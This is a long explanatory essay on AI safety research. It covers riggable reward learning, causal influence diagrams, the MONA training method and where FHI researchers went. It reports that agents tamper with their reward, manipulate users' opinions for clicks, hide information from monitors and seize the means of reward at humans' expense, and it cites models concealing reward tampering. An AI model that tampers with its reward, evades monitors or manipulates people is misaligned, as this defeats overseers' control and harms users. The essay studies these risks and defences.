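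The substitute can be odd, as it is for the child who considers all four pairs of answers equally likely. The child's true reward would be 14.5 if both parents favour banking, 5.5 if they disagree and −3.5 if both favour medicine. After the mother says "banker", agreement on banking and disagreement are equally likely, so the expected reward is 10. After the father says "doctor", disagreement and agreement on medicine are equally likely, so it is 1. Both averages are correct, but no parent proposed a reward of 14.5, which comes from a new reward function equal to one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

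The theorem also implies that an agent may learn the wrong thing even when it cannot influence what it learns. The chess player's learning process is unriggable, so some uninfluenceable process leads to exactly the same behaviour, including the thrown games.

### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, for example, can't change what that reward is. If the instruction refers to the reward that someone *will* write in an hour, the agent can write its own. But if it refers to what someone *would have* written in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, tampering is useless again. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

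Formally, the designers choose a default policy π, such as doing nothing. For each possible environment, they define the true reward as whatever the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed π there:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ)

Whatever the agent really does can then only tell it which environment it is in.

They tested this on a grid of 4 by 3 squares. The father is one square west of the start and the mother two squares east. Money lies just to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope just to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. An agent that has asked nobody gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so for this agent the correct career is whatever she would say. Both agents learned by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each set-up:

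| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent learns to do | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
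| They agree, with equal odds of either answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only an answer it has received counts. In the second, it avoids asking because it values a 50% chance that banking is right more than the certainty that medicine is. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, although the mother would disagree with him half the time.

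The comparison slightly favors the counterfactual agent, because the researchers took the mother's answer as correct and that agent was built to follow her answer. The standard agent could at best have tied. The more useful result is that an ordinary learning algorithm found all of these evasions without prompting.

### What the repair assumes

The agent needs to know, at least probabilistically, how its environment and the learning process work, or it can't infer what would have happened under the default policy. Someone also has to choose that policy well. If the default policy had sent the agent in the grid to the father, his answer would have determined the agent's reward function. The designers must also define the words in the instruction. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process based on "asking a parent" needs definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to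 the world, but they left those definitions out of the paper's scope.

Armstrong and colleagues admitted a harder problem, which is that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. The agent can manipulate any feedback people continue to give, but if they fix the process in advance, they can't correct its mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues hoped for a compromise that would be "almost unriggable" and still easy to change.

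Nobody appears to have used the counterfactual method in a large trained system. The agents in the grid had 36 possible states and stored their values in a table. A language model would have to estimate what its raters would have said if it had behaved differently, and its developers would have to check that the estimate was honest.

Another repair in the paper adds a correction to the reward whenever an action would shift the expected reward function, so that the shift is cancelled, much as Armstrong's *Utility Indifference* compensated an agent for what it lost. Suppose one action guarantees reward R, the other makes the reward R or R′ depending on a fair coin flip, and the default is the first action. The correction for choosing the coin flip is half of R minus half of R′. If the flip then yields R, the agent's reward becomes 1.5R − 0.5R′, which gives it an unwanted incentive to do badly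 by R′.

A cruder but possibly more practical remedy is to let the agent check several sources of reward data against each other. Everitt and colleagues report a 2017 result that this greatly reduces the agent's incentive to corrupt the data. According to *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, agents that learn from people while working alongside one another may also try to change each other's reward functions, because that changes how the others behave.

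### When the agent takes over the reward

Armstrong and his co-authors had set aside the question of how an agent knows what its feedback refers to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) take up that question in a more alarming paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and argue that an agent can never answer it from its observations.

Suppose people press a button to reward a household robot whenever the kitchen is clean. The robot might conclude that reward comes from clean kitchens, or that it comes from the button. Every reward it has received fits the second hypothesis, since somebody pressed the button each time, and no later observation can refute it. The robot can test which hypothesis is right by pressing the button itself while the kitchen is dirty. If the reward arrives, it comes from the button and doesn't depend on the kitchen being clean.

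Making the right reward a fact about the world doesn't help here, because the state of the kitchen and the state of the button are both such facts, and an uninfluenceable learning process could be about either.

Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent would probably interfere with its own reward if four assumptions hold. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment. It must understand what it could gain by testing them, and act on that. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, and it must have little to lose by running the test. To conclude that the interference would lead to catastrophe, they also assume that an agent with enough options will have some way to take control of the reward, and that it can beat the people who try to stop it.

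A robot that has seized its button can still be dangerous, because it can always make its hold on the button a little more secure, and that takes energy and materials. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving none for growing food. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*, Cohen said he would be "extremely uncertain" what would happen if resources were infinite, but that finite resources make competition unavoidable.

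Cohen and colleagues discuss agents that care only about the near future, agents that imitate people, agents that avoid risk, and quantilizers, which choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one. They have concerns about all of these and about inverse reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that every possible design fails. Cohen has continued to look for a safer design, most recently in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

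Critics mostly objected to the assumption that an agent forms theories about reward and then pursues whatever the best theory recommends. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts a network during training, and the network may end up pursuing something other than reward. A monk can predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because taking it would change what he cares about. An agent might likewise understand that pressing its own button would bring reward and still leave the button alone. Cohen discussed this objection on the Hear This Idea podcast, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Defenders of the argument reply that an agent is optimising reward if it judges success by how much reward it observes and pursues success, whatever its deeper motive.

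I̶t is a strong objection to the word "would" in the argument and a weak one to "could".

Trained models sometimes tamper with their rewards. Anthropic found that models which do so don't always tell the user and sometimes try to hide it. That makes the behaviour a practical concern, but it doesn't establish that every sufficiently capable agent would tamper with its rewards. Researchers now try to measure how much a given model seeks reward, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. OpenAI staff did most of the training for that project.

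### Marcus Hutter's affiliation

DeepMind says it was not involved in the 2022 paper, although Hutter's listed affiliation makes the paper look like another tie between Oxford and the company. Vice's technology section, Motherboard, covered the paper under a headline that described Hutter as a Google DeepMind researcher and the paper as predicting the end of humanity. DeepMind then asked for its name to be removed. In Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, a spokesperson says that the paper listed the affiliation in "error", that Hutter had contributed only in his university role, and that the authors had requested corrections. Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction, but it kept the headline on the grounds that it corrects headlines only for factual errors.

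Hutter did work at DeepMind. The first line of his website listed his DeepMind post ahead of his honorary professorship at the Australian National University, and the paper included both. So the headline was accurate about his job, and "error" is too generous a description of an affiliation he advertised himself. DeepMind's narrower claim that it had no part in the work is still plausible, because many of its researchers hold university posts and publish through them, and Cohen had no obvious reason to back a false account.

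The Australian National University's record of *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, is a partial precedent. It lists Hutter under the university and two of his co-authors under DeepMind. But it also lists Tom Everitt under the university, and he was working at DeepMind by 2021, so the university may catalogue its own people under its own name.

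Vice was unconvinced and accused Google of using such dual affiliations to deflect criticism. It compared the case to that of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist. By its account, Google told her to retract a critical paper and then fired her. The comparison goes too far on Vice's evidence, since Vice doesn't report that DeepMind asked Hutter to withdraw anything, though the company did decline to say whether it agreed with his conclusions.

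The 2022 paper's link to FHI is also weak. Vice describes Hutter's co-authors only as researchers at Oxford University, and the university's notice came from its engineering department, not from FHI. FHI had been much less strict than DeepMind in counting papers as its own. In 2016 it included two that Leike had largely written in Australia before he joined. By that standard, DeepMind could have claimed the 2022 paper.

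## Causal diagrams of an agent's incentives, 2019 to 2026

By 2019, researchers at FHI and DeepMind had separate theories about why an agent might resist interruption or steer its own reward. Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of FHI looked for one method that would cover such problems. They drew the agent and its surroundings as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and used the arrows to work out which things the agent could benefit from knowing or changing. Everitt, Carey and colleagues explain in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that they study incentives because how people train an agent often shapes them in subtle and surprising ways.

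### How the joint work began

The first paper on the method came from DeepMind alone. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked which parts of its environment an agent might have an incentive to observe, and which to control. In the acknowledgements of a doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is unclear whether these talks came before the paper, which first appeared in February 2019.

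Carey's first paper in this series was *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), written with Eric Langlois, Everitt and Shane Legg. It corrected a fault in the 2019 definitions, which counted incentives to control things the agent could not affect. A third paper, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), replaced both earlier papers and set out the four concepts explained below. It gives Carey's address as the University of Oxford. A profile by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), which supported the work, describes Carey as a research fellow at FHI and a doctoral student in statistics.

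In late 2020, Carey and Everitt founded a working group on the subject. The Future of Humanity Institute credited it with four papers in major conferences and journals, but Carey was an author of only one, and two had no Oxford author. The group later grew beyond the two institutions. In the slides for a 2023 conference tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) listed 13 members, five at Oxford, two at Google DeepMind and six at other universities.

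### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- *Chance nodes* stand for facts about the world, such as a user's opinions.
- *Decision nodes* stand for what the agent chooses.
- *Utility nodes* stand for what the agent tries to maximise. No arrows leave them.

An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*. It means that the agent can observe something before it chooses.

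The diagram contains no numbers, so a researcher turns it into a full model by giving each chance and utility node a function that sets its value from the nodes that point to it, plus some random noise. The decision node gets no function until the agent picks a policy. Many models fit the same diagram, and the tests below use only the arrows. If a diagram fails a test, no model that fits it has the incentive. If it passes, at least one model does, but others may not.

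Everitt and Carey's group proved these results for diagrams with a single decision. The results can also cover the choice of a whole policy, which can count as one decision. The theory for agents that make several linked decisions is still incomplete.

### What an agent can use: predicting grades

Suppose a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades. It wants accurate predictions that don't depend on race or gender. In the example from *Agent Incentives*, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade at university. Gender has no effect on grades. The program sees each applicant's school and gender. With ⇢ for information links, the arrows are:

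race → high school → education → grade → accuracy

high school ⇢ predicted grade

gender ⇢ predicted grade

predicted grade → accuracy

A variable has *value of information* if an agent that could observe it before deciding could achieve a higher expected utility. To test for this, add an information link from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one already. Then look for a path from the variable to the utility that still carries information, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Two rules determine whether it does:

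- Along a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, information passes between A and C unless the agent knows B.
- Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, information passes only if the agent knows B or something that B affects. A flat battery and an empty tank can each stop a car, so once a driver knows the car won't start, finding the battery charged makes an empty tank more likely.

High school passes the test because nothing blocks the path through education and grade. Gender fails. Race also fails, because the program already knows the school, and race is linked to the grade only through the school. The test works because a variable whose paths are all blocked can't change the agent's estimate of any option, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. If a path is open, a researcher can choose the functions so that it carries useful information.

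A *response incentive* concerns what the agent's decisions depend on, whether or not the agent observes it, while value of information concerns what the agent would benefit from observing. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently if the variable changed. The test is to delete the information links from observations that the agent can ignore, then check whether arrows still lead from the variable to the decision. Here the link from gender disappears, but race → high school ⇢ predicted grade remains. An optimal policy can ignore everything that reaches it only through a deleted link, so the test never misses a response incentive.

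Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on race means that every optimal predictor is *counterfactually unfair*: it would have predicted a different grade for the same applicant if their race had been different, along with everything that race affects. Their remedy is to hide the high school from the program, which has an odd side effect:

| What the predictor sees | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
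|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | No | Yes |
| Gender only | Yes | No |

Before the change, the program doesn't need data on race, because the school already provides any information about grades that race would. After the change, its predictions no longer depend on race, but it would use data on race if it had access to it. The change therefore fails if another input is correlated with race.

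Designers of a shutdown button want the opposite, an agent whose decisions do respond to the instruction to shut down. Such an agent might still influence whether anyone presses the button, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt proved that the human overseer comes to no harm if the agent obeys the instruction and is cautious about what its shutdown leaves behind, and the overseer is vigilant enough to give the instruction when it is needed. Keeping the overseer vigilant would require the agent to pass on all the information the overseer needs, and nobody yet has a theory of how to achieve this.

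### What an agent would change: recommending posts

The second example is a program that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. It relies on a model of the user's opinions, and the posts may change those opinions:

original opinions → model of opinions ⇢ posts

original opinions → influenced opinions

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting it directly. The test is whether, after the useless information links are deleted, a path of arrows leads from the variable to the utility. If there is no such path, changing the variable can't affect the utility, either directly or by giving the agent better information. Every variable in this diagram passes, including the user's original opinions. The program would benefit if its users had always been easy to predict, but its posts can't change what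 users thought before seeing them.

An *instrumental control incentive* leaves out such impossible cases. A variable qualifies if arrows lead from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Influenced opinions qualify, but original opinions no longer do, because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

For the formal definition, let X_d be the value that the variable X would take if the agent chose d. Let U with the subscript X_d be the utility if X alone reacted to d, while everything else followed the agent's real decision. There is an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy and some d,

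E[ U_(X_d) | observations ] ≠ E[ U | observations ]

Suppose the program can show a mild post or an angry one. Mild posts leave users calm, angry posts make them angry, and the chance of a click is as follows:

| | Calm user | Angry user |
|---|---|---|
| Mild post | 50% | 50% |
| Angry post | 40% | 80% |

The best policy is to show the angry post, which gets clicks 80% of the time. If it left the user as calm as the mild post would, it would get clicks only 40% of the time. Because these rates differ, there is an incentive to control the user's opinions. The 40% is also lower than the mild post's 50%, so the angry post is worth showing only because of its effect on the user.

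If no arrows lead from the decision to X, X can't react to d. If none lead from X to the utility, its reaction doesn't affect the utility. In either case the two sides of the formula are equal, which proves that the test never misses an incentive of this kind.

To remove the incentive, the designers change the objective. They stop rewarding real clicks and reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions:

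posts → predicted clicks

model of opinions → predicted clicks

The posts still affect the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward. In the numerical example, the angry post now earns 0.4 and the mild one 0.5, so the program shows the mild post. The program still has an incentive to get predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the user.

The model has to predict what the *original* user would click on. If developers train it on clicks from people whose views earlier posts have changed, the reward will again depend on that influence. Everitt and his co-authors suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. Even then, the program may change people's opinions by accident, because the concept covers only influence that benefits the agent.

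### Leaving one path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalised this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Sebastian Farquhar listed both Oxford and DeepMind as affiliations, Carey listed Oxford, and Everitt listed DeepMind. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to define a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few designers would want to decide which beliefs a recommender should be rewarded for producing. The method therefore rewards an action for all its effects except those that pass through the delicate part. To compute the reward, designers use the value that the delicate part would have had under some default behaviour. The counterfactual method for making reward learning uninfluenceable is a special case of this approach.

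In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, where barging gains nothing, and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. (It has no incentive to help them out, either.)

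The researchers then simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Their method slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. For the method to be safe, the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. One bad example can disprove stability, but Farquhar and his co-authors know of no general way to prove it.

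### Where the graph comes from

All of these methods require someone to draw the right graph, and data alone may not be enough to identify it. In an example from Carey's thesis, a variable W always copies the decision D. The formulas U = W + D and U = 2D then fit the data equally well, but W is a means to U only if the first formula is correct. Only an experiment that sets W separately from D can show which formula is correct.

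In the test for instrumental control, a missing arrow is a worse mistake than an extra one, because it can hide a real incentive, while an extra arrow can at worst cause a false alarm. A cautious designer could draw every arrow that might exist, but the graph would then rule out almost no incentives.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that many of the arrows follow from the designers' own choices. The designers decide what the program observes and how to calculate its reward, so they know those parts of the graph. This is a good answer for the recommender's new objective, where safety depends on an arrow that the designers themselves left out. It is a weaker answer for how posts affect people or how race correlates with other data. In later papers, the group also proposes finding the graph by experiment or getting it from the agent.

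### Finding an agent by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) says that researchers often assume a causal model of an agent without much justification. It defines an agent as anything that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. Four of the six authors were at DeepMind. Farquhar listed an Oxford affiliation but had begun the work at DeepMind, and Matt MacDermott was at Imperial College London.

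Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. There is cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse time to learn this, it starts going left. It also switches if they change the ice so that it usually slips. These reactions mark the mouse's choice as a decision. To find out what the mouse is after, the experimenters can make its chance of finding cheese independent of where it ends up. It then stops reacting to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

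A rock that happens to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent under this definition. A thermostat isn't one either, since it would not adapt to a heater that cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Similarly, a fixed policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually not an agent, while the training process is, which makes the definition awkward to use for deciding whether a particular trained model is an agent.

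Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions. Experimenters must be able to change how each variable works, and the agents must learn of every change and respond optimally. That is feasible in a simulation but hard with a million website users. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm can give different answers for two descriptions of essentially the same system, and it proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes or no. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind attempts to detect goals, whether from a system's behaviour or from its inner workings.

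### What capable agents must have learned

The other answer is that a sufficiently capable agent must already contain the causal knowledge that these methods need. Richens and Everitt (2024), both at Google DeepMind, proved a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an agent that knows when and how someone has changed its environment, and that still chooses well after any of a large set of changes. Its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment, exactly if the agent is optimal and approximately if it is close to optimal.

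The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose it bets on whether a hidden switch is on, and the switch is on with an unknown probability x. Experimenters tell the agent that they will leave the switch alone with probability p and otherwise turn it off. The chance that it is on is now px, so an optimal agent bets on "on" only while px is above 1/2. If it changes its bet at p = 0.625, then x must be 0.8. With several variables, the same method can also be used to find which variables affect which others.

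Richens and Everitt present this as a reply to people who doubt that causal methods are practical. But the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. In such tasks the agent can't use any part of its environment as a means to its goal, so the instrumental control incentives that worry safety researchers can't arise. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other tasks.

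A later theorem does cover agents that act on their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that people can give many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. Its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The researchers give it either-or goals and watch which half it pursues. A goal might be, for instance, to make a faulty door open either at most seven times in ten tries or more than seven times. By varying the number and watching where the agent switches, they can estimate how often the door opens. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in their estimate is at most

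√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,000. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, and the researchers prove that its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. David Abel, one of the four authors, had been an intern at FHI. All four listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, so the paper is at most an indirect result of the link with Oxford.

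The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and partly random behaviour, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) addresses the same question for decisions under uncertainty. However, Richens and colleagues extract a table of which states follow which actions. Such a table usually doesn't show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and it doesn't show whether the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

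Carey, who had worked with Everitt for years, was not fully persuaded by the 2024 argument, pointing out that no real system copes with every possible change to its environment, so it need not have learned the whole causal model. What it has learned may be spread over millions of weights, where its designers can't easily read it. This objection seems right for current systems. The theorems give a reason to look for a causal graph inside a capable agent, but a designer checking a product before release still has to draw most of the graph by hand.

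### Language models

No developer is publicly known to have used these diagrams to design or approve a language model it deployed. Researchers have used them in experiments on language models, and the most developed example is Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It presents a training method meant to stop a model from learning multi-step schemes, such as tampering with a test now in order to pass it later. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it, whereas this method bases the reward only on the action's immediate result and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later.

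In the diagram of ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through later states to later rewards, all of which count towards the agent's objective. With the new method, later rewards don't count for that action, so no path leads through a later state to the agent's objective. The test for instrumental control therefore implies that the agent has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. The objection about knowing the right graph is weak here because the developers remove the path themselves when they write the training code.

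In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. This got past a monitor and produced higher scores than should have been possible without knowing nationality. With the new method, the model scored about as well as is possible without that knowledge. Another experiment, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong, used a small grid in which an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice.

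Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. It prevents a model from learning strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, both good and bad. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking, and it might scheme for reasons that this training didn't give it. A diagram shows what an objective rewards, which may differ from what a trained network learns to pursue.

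Other members of the Causal Incentives Working Group have worked on language models too. The group lists a 2023 paper that defines deception in causal terms and illustrates the definition with experiments on language models, and a 2024 paper that turns intention into a behavioural test for these models. In June 2024, Carey called the use of such concepts in AI design a "partial success" and counted only a handful of practical follow-ups. One reason there are so few is that the graphs show whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, and a developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know both.

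## Where FHI's researchers went, 2016 to 2026

Ryan Carey, FHI's main author on causal diagrams, now works at Optiver, a trading firm, according to a list Evans keeps of the people he has mentored and what they were doing in about September 2025. Twelve of them worked with Evans between 2016 and 2018, when FHI and DeepMind were meeting regularly. Two of the twelve were at DeepMind, a third used to work there, and three had worked at OpenAI. The other six had gone to a university, two non-profits, a start-up, a trading firm and independent research. The list covers only one mentor, and some people on it never had a formal post at FHI, but it suggests that DeepMind was only one of several places where FHI's young researchers ended up.

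### The moves to DeepMind

At least seven people worked at FHI, or closely with its staff, and later at DeepMind:

| Person | Role at FHI | Move to DeepMind | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Researcher, then research associate | Direct, by January 2017 | Anthropic, after OpenAI |
| David Abel | Intern, 2016 | Indirect, by 2025 | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Tom McGrath | Worked with Evans, 2018 | Date unclear; has since left | Chief scientist and co-founder, Goodfire |
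| Zac Kenton | Research assistant to Evans, 2018 | Indirect, after an Oxford postdoc, by 2022 | Staff research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Project manager, until 2017 | Indirect, after an Oxford doctorate and fellowship, 2022 | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Allan Dafoe | Head of the governance team | Direct, 2021 | Senior director, Google DeepMind |
| Toby Shevlane | Part-time researcher on the governance team | After an Oxford doctorate, by 2023 | Chief executive and co-founder, Mantic |

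Only Leike and Dafoe clearly went straight from a primary position at FHI to one at DeepMind, and Leike had been at FHI only briefly.

Farquhar took a much longer route to DeepMind. According to an early profile, *Seb Farquhar*, he had been a management consultant and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and he handled FHI's external relations. He left in 2017 for a doctorate with Yarin Gal, who runs OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, and studied how neural networks can represent their own uncertainty. He then held a research fellowship at Christ Church, an Oxford college, and joined DeepMind's safety team in 2022, according to OATML's *Sebastian Farquhar*. A newer profile, MATS's *Sebastian Farquhar*, lists him as a senior research scientist at DeepMind.

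Kenton took a similar path. According to his *About me*, he did a doctorate in string theory and cosmology, worked as a research assistant under Evans at FHI, did a postdoc in Gal's group and then joined DeepMind. So two of the four still at the company learned or practised machine learning in the same Oxford group after leaving FHI. FHI may well have interested them in AI safety, but Gal's group probably did more to make them employable at an AI company.

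Clare Lyle and Vladimir Mikulik are harder to classify. Lyle was a research intern at FHI in 2017, working with Miles Brundage on AI strategy, and later became a machine learning researcher at DeepMind. Sandberg prints a photograph of Mikulik, who also went on to work at DeepMind, with Leike at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018. The caption doesn't give Mikulik's role, and visitors often joined such discussions. It is also unclear whether Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, belongs in this group.

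### OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups

OpenAI hired several people from this circle. Brundage, who wrote a career guide to AI policy while at FHI, joined the company in 2018 and left in 2024. Girish Sastry and William Saunders, the interns who worked with Evans on blocking catastrophes in Atari games, also joined OpenAI. Evans lists Sastry as an independent researcher and Saunders as a member of Anthropic's alignment science team. After DeepMind, Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI, and he now works at Anthropic.

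Evans runs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. Its best-known finding is that a language model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as write insecure code, can start to give harmful advice and deceive people on unrelated subjects. Stuart Armstrong is chief mathematician of a start-up he co-founded, which Ough describes as trying to develop fundamentally safe AI. Toby Ord stayed in Oxford, at the Martin School. Eric Drexler is now at the research institute RAND Europe.

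Jade Leung, who helped found and lead FHI's governance team, went to OpenAI and then to the British government's AI Security Institute. GovAI's *Team* page lists her current posts as chief technology officer of the institute and AI adviser to the Prime Minister.

### Allan Dafoe and the governance team

At Yale, Dafoe had studied why great powers go to war or stay at peace, including reputation and honour as motives for war, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. In 2017 he set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI to work on a question that technical safety research leaves open, which is whether companies and states will choose to build safe AI even if someone finds out how. The program became FHI's largest team.

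His published work with DeepMind began before he moved there. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* came out in December 2020, with Dafoe as first author and mostly DeepMind researchers as co-authors. AI's most famous victories had come in games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but in driving, trade or diplomacy, everyone can gain by cooperating and lose by failing to. The paper sorts the abilities agents need to cooperate into four kinds: understanding what others want and are likely to do, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions such as shared rules or reputation systems.

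Understanding isn't enough for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents may know each other's preferences perfectly and still both defect, because defecting gives each a better result whatever the other does. If one can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other's best move is to cooperate, and both end up better off. The paper also discusses how this ability can do harm. An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and agents that cooperate well with each other may collude against everyone else. Dafoe also helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports such research.

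In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford told the governance team that he couldn't hold posts at both places, and the team's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his standing there. So the team left the university and became a non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says instead that the team left to escape restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty. The two accounts are compatible, since the team had already been thinking about becoming a non-profit to reduce administration, and Dafoe's job offer forced the decision. Oxford's refusal is still a little surprising, because two of its computer science professors had been dividing their time between the university and DeepMind since 2014.

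GovAI studies how governments might regulate AI companies, and at first it planned to have Dafoe, a DeepMind employee, as co-leader, which created a potential conflict of interest. It said that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that it took no money from private companies. Dafoe is now only an affiliate. Three of GovAI's other 25 affiliates and adjunct fellows also work at Google DeepMind, though that alone doesn't show that any of them came from FHI.

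Allan Dafoe first led a team on long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind, according to *Allan Dafoe*, a profile by CSER, a Cambridge research centre. By July 2024 he oversaw policy, risk assessment, procedures for reducing risks and tests of models for dangerous capabilities, he wrote in *Select Recorded Talks*. He is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

### Testing models for extreme risks

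Shevlane, who had trained in law, followed Dafoe to DeepMind. He describes his doctoral research as a study of the risks of AI proliferation, with the releases of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as case studies. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it needs to know beforehand what the model can do.

That problem is close to the subject of *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), which GovAI's *Toby Shevlane* puts first among his publications. Farquhar and Dafoe were co-authors, along with Paul Christiano and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The paper starts from the observation that developers of general-purpose AI tend to get harmful abilities along with the useful ones, often without aiming for them. It proposes two kinds of test:

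- *Dangerous capability evaluations* ask whether a model could do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems or manipulating people.
- *Alignment evaluations* ask whether it would be inclined to.

The second kind is harder, because a model may behave well only while someone is testing it. A cautious developer can therefore start with the first kind and assume the model would do badly on the second. The developer treats the model as dangerous, until there is good evidence otherwise, if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm should someone misuse it or should it have bad aims of its own. The results then inform decisions about whether to keep training the model, whom to release it to and how heavily to guard its weights.

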